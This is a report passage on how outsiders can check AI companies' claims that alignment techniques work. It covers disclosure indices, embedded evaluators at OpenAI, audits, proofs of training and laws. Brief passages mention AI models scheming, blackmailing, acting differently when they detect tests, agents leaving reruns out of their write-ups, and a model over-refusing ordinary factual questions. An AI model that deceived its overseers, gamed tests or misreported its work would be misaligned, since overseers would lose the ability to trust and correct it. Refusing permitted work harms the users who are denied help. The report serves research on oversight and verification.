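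### What companies disclose now

The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that most companies are far from meeting such a standard. Wan and colleagues gave 13 developers an average of about 41 points out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from a different set of companies and from stricter questions, as 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies did disclose less than before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

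About half the companies disclosed the stages of their training process and the objective of each, a smaller share than in earlier editions. The average score for disclosing properties of training data, such as size and subjects covered, was 15%. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Alignment techniques are a kind of mitigation, and companies disclose more about which mitigations they use than about how well they work. Eight of the 13 companies listed the mitigations they applied in post-training, and five said which risks each was meant to reduce, but only the three mentioned earlier published any evaluation of their effectiveness. The index has no indicator for ablations. Its question on effectiveness covers whether a company evaluates and discloses the impact of its mitigations, but not training runs or failed variants.

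Other comparisons of the companies also leave out ablations. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared what eight companies had disclosed about their risk evaluations. Four reported tests for scheming or other misalignment. The comparison covers test conditions, human baselines and measures, and for some risks it notes whether the company tested the version it released, which corresponds to the final item of the proposed standard. It does not cover experiments that isolate the effect of a training method. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) tracks disclosure from one release to the next with a fixed set of indicators, which avoids the problem of changing questions, but it covers only pretraining.

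### Objections

#### Trade secrets

Trade secrets are mainly a concern for the items on data and the starting model. A rough description of each is enough for readers to tell whether the training resembled the test and whether the model was much smaller than the released one. Competitors could also learn something from a list of failed methods, but the standard requires only a count.

The Transparency Index is some evidence that companies can disclose much more and stay in business. IBM scored 95, and Writer scored 72 without releasing its model's weights. Both sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want to know how a supplier built its model. OpenAI and Anthropic may have more to lose and less to gain from disclosure. The index also suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. That is a stronger reason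 to withhold details about text collected from the web than about dialogues the company's own model wrote.

#### Misuse

Some details could help people misuse a model. If a company publishes the attack prompts it used in robustness training, attackers can look for ones it left out. The company can withhold the prompts and still report their number and type, and whether the test used the same ones. Percentages and margins of error seldom help an attacker. A result showing that a certain weakness remains common might, but the company could delay publishing it until it has fixed the problem.

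Claims that security requires secrecy deserve some scrutiny. Anthropic and Google give security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both told Wan and colleagues enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for the indicator that covers this.

#### Contamination of tests

Published test prompts can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise the test. This is a good reason not to publish a whole alignment test, particularly one built around a few memorable scenarios. But withholding prompts conflicts with the Transparency Index's standard for reproducibility, which requires companies to publish code and prompts.

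The proposed standard requires a company only to describe the test, explain how it chose the test and state how many scenarios it has. A few examples would help readers judge whether the scenarios are realistic, and the company can stop using those examples once it has published them. It can publish the full set when it retires the test. Until then, outsiders can't check the scoring, so reviewers bound by confidentiality would have to do it.

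#### Cost

Repeating training runs can be expensive, but recording how many took place is easy. Meeting the standard mostly requires keeping records that a careful research team needs anyway. A company that can't say how many variants it tried has a problem with its research as well as its reporting, because its staff can't tell how much of the best result was luck.

Marin's experience suggests that working in public doesn't require a large staff either. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says that one person kept the run going on most days, though the post promotes Google's own chips and software, and the model was far smaller than the leading companies' models. The openness also brought the team a lot of free advice from outsiders when the model's error jumped repeatedly during training, and some of them said the run was doomed.

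#### The risk that companies publish less

A demanding standard could lead companies to disclose nothing. The number of companies that agreed to submit reports for the Transparency Index fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a business that sells to other companies. The index's indicators also became stricter in 2025, but Wan and colleagues don't show that this caused the drop.

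Readers would lose very little if a company removed an unsupported claim about method X and kept its test scores, because the claim was weak evidence. They would lose much more if researchers stopped writing detailed posts like the ones on Claude's blackmail or Gemini's training. Such posts attract criticism because they contain enough information to criticise. A standard that made these posts look worse for their omissions than a system card that gives no details would discourage the most open teams.

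To reduce that risk, the standard should apply to individual causal claims rather than whole documents. A team could label an early result as exploratory and give only the comparison and the approximate number of variants. The team would need to address all ten items when the company cites the result as a reason to consider a model safe or to remove another safeguard.

Credit for good reporting may also work better than penalties. Bell and Kampman cite a journal that began awarding badges to papers with public data and reported that their share rose from 3% to 39%. Asking companies for missing information may help too. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their initial scores, the companies clarified, corrected or added to an average of 19 answers each, and their scores rose by almost 10 points on average. Some of the missing information was evidently not secret, so a reader or journalist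 who asks how many runs an ablation used may get an answer.

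## Who can check what companies will not publish?

A company that won't publish its training data or experiment logs could still show them to outside reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. What the reviewers can verify about an ablation depends on what the company lets them see or run.

| Access | What a reviewer can verify | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | How the model behaves, including on tests the company didn't choose | How it would have behaved without the technique |
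| Snapshots trained with and without the technique | How much those models differ | Whether the company picked the pair from many |
| Experiment logs and training data | The baseline, and the number of runs and variants on record | Whether the records are complete, and whether a new run would give the same result |
| Everything needed to re-run the training | Whether the effect appears again, with new seeds and a better-tuned baseline | Whether it carries over to other models |

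Tests of the released model can't show that a technique caused its good behaviour. The other kinds of access can provide direct evidence about this, but reviewers seldom get them.

### Testing the released model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its own results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models covered sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

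The exchange showed, for example, that Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy. It also showed how much a score can depend on the grading, since Claude matched OpenAI's o3 in one jailbreak test only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. Its staff had found some of the test conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude, which may have different weaknesses.

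But the exercise covered only released models, so neither company could check what the other's training methods had contributed. In the same post, OpenAI credits part of GPT-5's improvement in refusing misuse to a new technique called Safe Completions. Anthropic could not have verified that claim by testing GPT-5 alone.

Most outside testing before a release has the same limit. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the group's assessments for system cards since 2024, most of which cover a final or nearly final version of a model. Some compare that version with earlier versions or other models, but no summary describes a comparison that isolates one training technique.

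### Comparing snapshots

Apollo has sometimes been able to compare versions of one model. With Anthropic's permission, it compared the released version of Claude Opus 4 with an early snapshot that it had advised against releasing. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that the released model schemed half as often as the snapshot when the prompt gave it no goal and no encouragement to pursue one. When the prompt pushed it strongly towards a goal, the rate didn't change significantly. The comparison covers everything Anthropic did between the two versions, so it can't show which changes reduced scheming, but it does show that the reduction depended on the prompt.

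The reward-seeking study by Højmark and colleagues, described earlier, went further by testing four snapshots from one RL run of OpenAI's o3. The run included no safety training, so differences between the snapshots reflect the effect of more RL aimed at capabilities. Six of the study's eight authors work at Apollo and the other two at OpenAI.

Outsiders have probably come closest to examining an ablation of an alignment technique in OpenAI and Apollo's 2025 study of training against covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes it as a stress test of an early method. Apollo could test models from before and after the training. The rate of covert misbehaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought ...*. Evidence that test awareness explained part of the drop made the method look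 less effective, which suggests that the collaboration didn't stop Apollo from looking for problems. Still, Apollo helped develop both the tests and the study, so this was joint research rather than an independent check of a finished claim.

A company that has already trained both versions could arrange such a check fairly cheaply. It could give reviewers access to the two models without saying which one had the technique, and the reviewers could run their own tests, which would not have been used in developing either model.

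The reviewers would also need the models from every training run of each version, because testing on more prompts can't correct for a lucky run. If the company supplies the best of ten models trained with the technique and the worst of ten trained without it, reviewers who test carefully will still find a difference that is partly or wholly due to luck.

### Reading the logs and the data

Logs can reveal this kind of selection. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes two ways for outsiders to examine more than the models themselves. In a data inspection, reviewers examine the SFT datasets, the RL tasks and rewards, and the model's outputs during RL. In a process review, the company shares a record of what staff noticed during training and whether they responded by adding data, changing a reward or going back to an earlier snapshot.

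Apollo designed both to detect scheming, but a process review would also work for an ablation. Apollo worries that a company may fix one visible problem after another until it has, in effect, trained the model to look good, even if each fix is reasonable by itself. A team that keeps revising a dataset until the deception score falls is doing something similar, and a log of the revisions would show how many it tried.

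Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as a new algorithm. Reviewers can examine bulk data on the company's own computers, with limits on how much they can take away. Short secrets are harder to protect because a reviewer can't forget them, so companies have to rely on nondisclosure agreements. The number of training runs and failed variants is neither kind of secret.

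Reviewers may be able to check a company's training data without seeing all of it. Apollo suggests that they could write instructions for an AI grader, and the company would run the grader on its data and return the scores. For an ablation, the grader could score how closely each training example resembles the company's test. Apollo acknowledges that reviewers would probably need to see some raw examples to write good instructions. A first trial could use an old training run, or only the training data from between two model snapshots that behave very differently.

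Apollo has a stake in the idea because it intends to carry out such assessments, but its argument about timing is strong. Tests of a finished model can delay a release, whereas reviewers can examine a training run while it is under way.

A dishonest or careless company could still hand over incomplete records. In a Lawfare interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss a "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. Reviewers of an ablation could compare the researchers' notes with the computing cluster's records, which normally list a job even if nobody wrote it up. If the cluster ran 60 fine-tuning jobs for a project that reported three models, the reviewers could at least ask why.

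### Reviewers inside OpenAI

In September 2026, the leading companies promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about whether models try to subvert their developers' control: whether training encourages it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), include access to selected snapshots, relevant training data and "training intervention records". Those records could contain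 much of what a reviewer needs to check an ablation.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, with access to snapshots and to the model's outputs during training. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce is studying the quality of some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can review selected tests, many transcripts and the models' raw reasoning. The project could show whether a drop in the deception score on one of those tests is good evidence that the model deceives less, but not which training method caused the drop.

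None of the announced tasks involves checking an ablation. The closest is Apollo's question about what training encourages, because answering it may involve finding out what effect particular datasets had.

The reviewers can publish their findings, with restrictions. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls the content of its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

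Under one of its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would matter a good deal for an ablation, because staff may be the only people who know how many versions of a dataset they abandoned, particularly if nobody wrote it down. If OpenAI declined to confirm how many there were, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't get the number.

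NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' view that the programme falls far short of the promised access. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It has to ask for anything beyond the agreed scope, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of reviewers but thinks OpenAI is retreating from its chief executive's original pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, by early December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

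These complaints are serious for a review of whether a model is safe, because a problem may lie in whatever the reviewers can't see. Checking one ablation requires only the records of one project, so a reviewer with narrow access could do it if the company shared the right records.

### Proposals for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes making outside review routine. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a company's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. These audits would cover individual models and the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions.

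The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, each giving more confidence in the findings than the one below it. The highest is meant to be reliable enough to support a treaty. The lowest, which the proposal recommends as a baseline for frontier AI, roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. If that description is right, a baseline audit would probably leave most ablation claims unchecked.

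Auditors would also have to choose which claims to verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds its reviews around confirming or refuting a company's broad safety claims, such as that training didn't encourage subversion. A claim about a single dataset will seem minor by comparison unless the company relies on that dataset to argue that a model is safe.

Independent auditors can't afford to repeat much training themselves. AVERI had raised $7.5 million at its launch, less than IBM spent on its small Granite model. It was aiming for $13 million to support 14 staff. Auditors who want a new training run will need the company to carry it out under conditions the auditors set.

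### AI agents that search the logs

AI agents might do the tedious work of reading the records of hundreds of experiments. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 82 research tasks, one of them an ablation audit. The agent receives a draft paper and 150 experiment logs. It must find which combinations of three components are missing and judge whether their absence looks like cherry-picking.

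Three components, each on or off, make eight combinations. The draft's table has only six, with 25 seeds for each.

| Components present | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1% |
| C | 67.9% |
| A | 78.0% |
| A and C | 85.6% |
| A and B | 90.2% |
| A, B and C | 98.1% |
| B | Missing |
| B and C | Missing |

The draft's results don't establish its conclusion that A is the primary driver of performance. Adding A to the bare system raises accuracy by 17.9 points, and adding B to a system with A raises it by 12.2, but both combinations missing from the table have B without A. Repeating each experiment 25 times therefore can't show what B does alone. If B alone reached 85%, it would improve the bare system more than A does, and the conclusion would be wrong.

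The best combination of model and software, which used Claude Opus 4.7, passed 68.3% of the 82 tasks. Only nine of the 20 combinations passed a related task called "baseline-inflation-detector". In another, which contained fabricated data, every reported result ended in the same digits, but the vast majority missed the pattern and criticised smaller flaws. Newer models will probably do better. The benchmark is small, and it scores answers by matching patterns in their text, so a good audit that uses unexpected words might fail.

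An agent could also help with confidentiality by reading the logs on the company's computers and returning only its findings. The company and the reviewers would have to agree on the model and its instructions, and check a sample of its work, especially if similar agents ran the original experiments. Epoch AI found that such agents may leave reruns out of their write-ups.

Real ablations are harder to audit than the benchmark task. The benchmark task has three components, so anyone can list the eight combinations and see that two are missing. A team revising a safety dataset has no fixed list of versions, so a deleted log leaves no obvious gap. To detect the deletion, the agent would need an independent list of jobs, such as the cluster's records.

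### What open developers let outsiders re-run

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes nearly everything needed to repeat an ablation on its OLMo models: the weights, the training data and code, the tests, and snapshots from different stages of training. An outside team can start from the snapshot before SFT, remove the safety examples from the SFT data, and train again. It can also run more seeds, tune the baseline, or replace the safety examples with ordinary ones.

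Ai2 has published an ablation of this kind for Tülu 3, a post-training recipe from 2024 that it applied to Meta's Llama models. It removed the safety data from SFT and found that the removal had little effect on the model's other skills. Readers who doubt the result can download the data and repeat the experiment. The models are small enough for a university group to repeat a stage of fine-tuning, though few groups could afford to repeat the pretraining.

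Openness is harder for RL because the reward may depend on another model, software or live web pages. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that developers who release such an agent typically provide the model and its training data but no faithful version of the reward that others can run, so no one outside can check whether the reward matched what the agent did. Without such a version, outsiders also couldn't repeat an ablation of a new reward.

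Experiments on open models can show outsiders whether a closed company's technique works elsewhere, how much results vary between runs, and whether a simpler baseline does as well. Google DeepMind used Olmo 3's data in this way when it traced the source of Gemini's unwanted behaviors. If a method repeatedly fails on several well-tuned open models, a reader should be less confident in a general claim that it improves alignment.

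Outsiders can't confirm a company's own figure by experimenting on OLMo, because it differs from a frontier model in size, pretraining and amount of RL, all of which changed the results in the studies described earlier. They also can't test a method the company hasn't described, such as OpenAI's new robustness training for GPT-6 Astra.

### Proofs of training

Cryptography might let a company prove how it trained a model without revealing the data. The company would first publish hashes of its data, code and starting weights, then save snapshots at regular intervals during training.

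The simplest way to check the run is to repeat parts of it. A verifier picks some intervals at random, starts from the snapshot at the beginning of each, runs the same code on the same data and compares the result with the next snapshot. If the company faked a share f of the intervals and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is about:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − f)^k

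If the company faked 10% of the intervals, checking 20 would catch the fakery 88% of the time. The verifier has to tolerate small numerical differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. The verifier also has to see the data for the intervals it checks, so a company would want the checking done on its own premises or by someone it trusts.

A zero-knowledge proof removes that need by giving mathematical evidence that a calculation was done correctly while revealing nothing else about it. The main problem is computing time. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports a proof time of about 15 minutes for one training step of a network with 10 million parameters. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger and train for a very large number of steps. Proving a short stage of fine-tuning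 on a small proxy model is more realistic.

For an ablation, the company would need a proof for each version of the model. Together, the proofs could show that both versions came from the same starting weights and code, and that their data differed only in the component under test. This would rule out an undisclosed change to one version.

The proofs would not show that the comparison was fair. A proof can be valid even if the company trained the baseline with a terrible learning rate. The company can also generate proofs for 20 pairs of runs and publish only the best pair, unless it has to register every run before training starts. The proofs also would not show whether the test measures deception or only the model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

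### What the law requires

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a company to compare a model with a version that lacks a particular mitigation. The European rules come closest to requiring evidence that mitigations work.

Under the EU AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must test them, and assess and reduce the most serious risks. They must also keep technical documentation that describes the training methods, including alignment and fine-tuning, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The public doesn't see it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can demand information or evaluate a model itself. It could ask for the records behind an ablation claim, although the Act doesn't mention ablations.

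The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, is more detailed. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess whether their mitigations work as planned and whether people could get round them, particularly if their decision to accept a risk depends on a specific mitigation. They report the results to the AI Office. A company can meet this commitment by attacking the finished model and showing that it resists the attacks, which is good evidence of safety but doesn't show which part of the training made it resistant.

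Another of the Code's commitments could help outsiders more. With some exceptions, signatories agree to give independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Evaluators could compare this version with the released model to measure the combined effect of the company's harmlessness training.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't set a standard of proof for whether mitigations work, and developers can redact trade secrets.

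SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This might deter a company from inventing a result, but it would be much harder to use against a sentence such as "ablations show that method X reduced deception", which is true even if only one of the company's 20 comparisons showed a reduction.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Even the original duty covered only tests, not training, so it would have helped outsiders repeat a measurement but not an ablation.

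Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Evaluators with a legal right to be there would depend less on a company's goodwill than the reviewers now at OpenAI do. To check an ablation, they would also need the right to see failed experiments and to ask for a new training run. The law would also need to require companies to keep records of any experiment they cite as evidence of safety.
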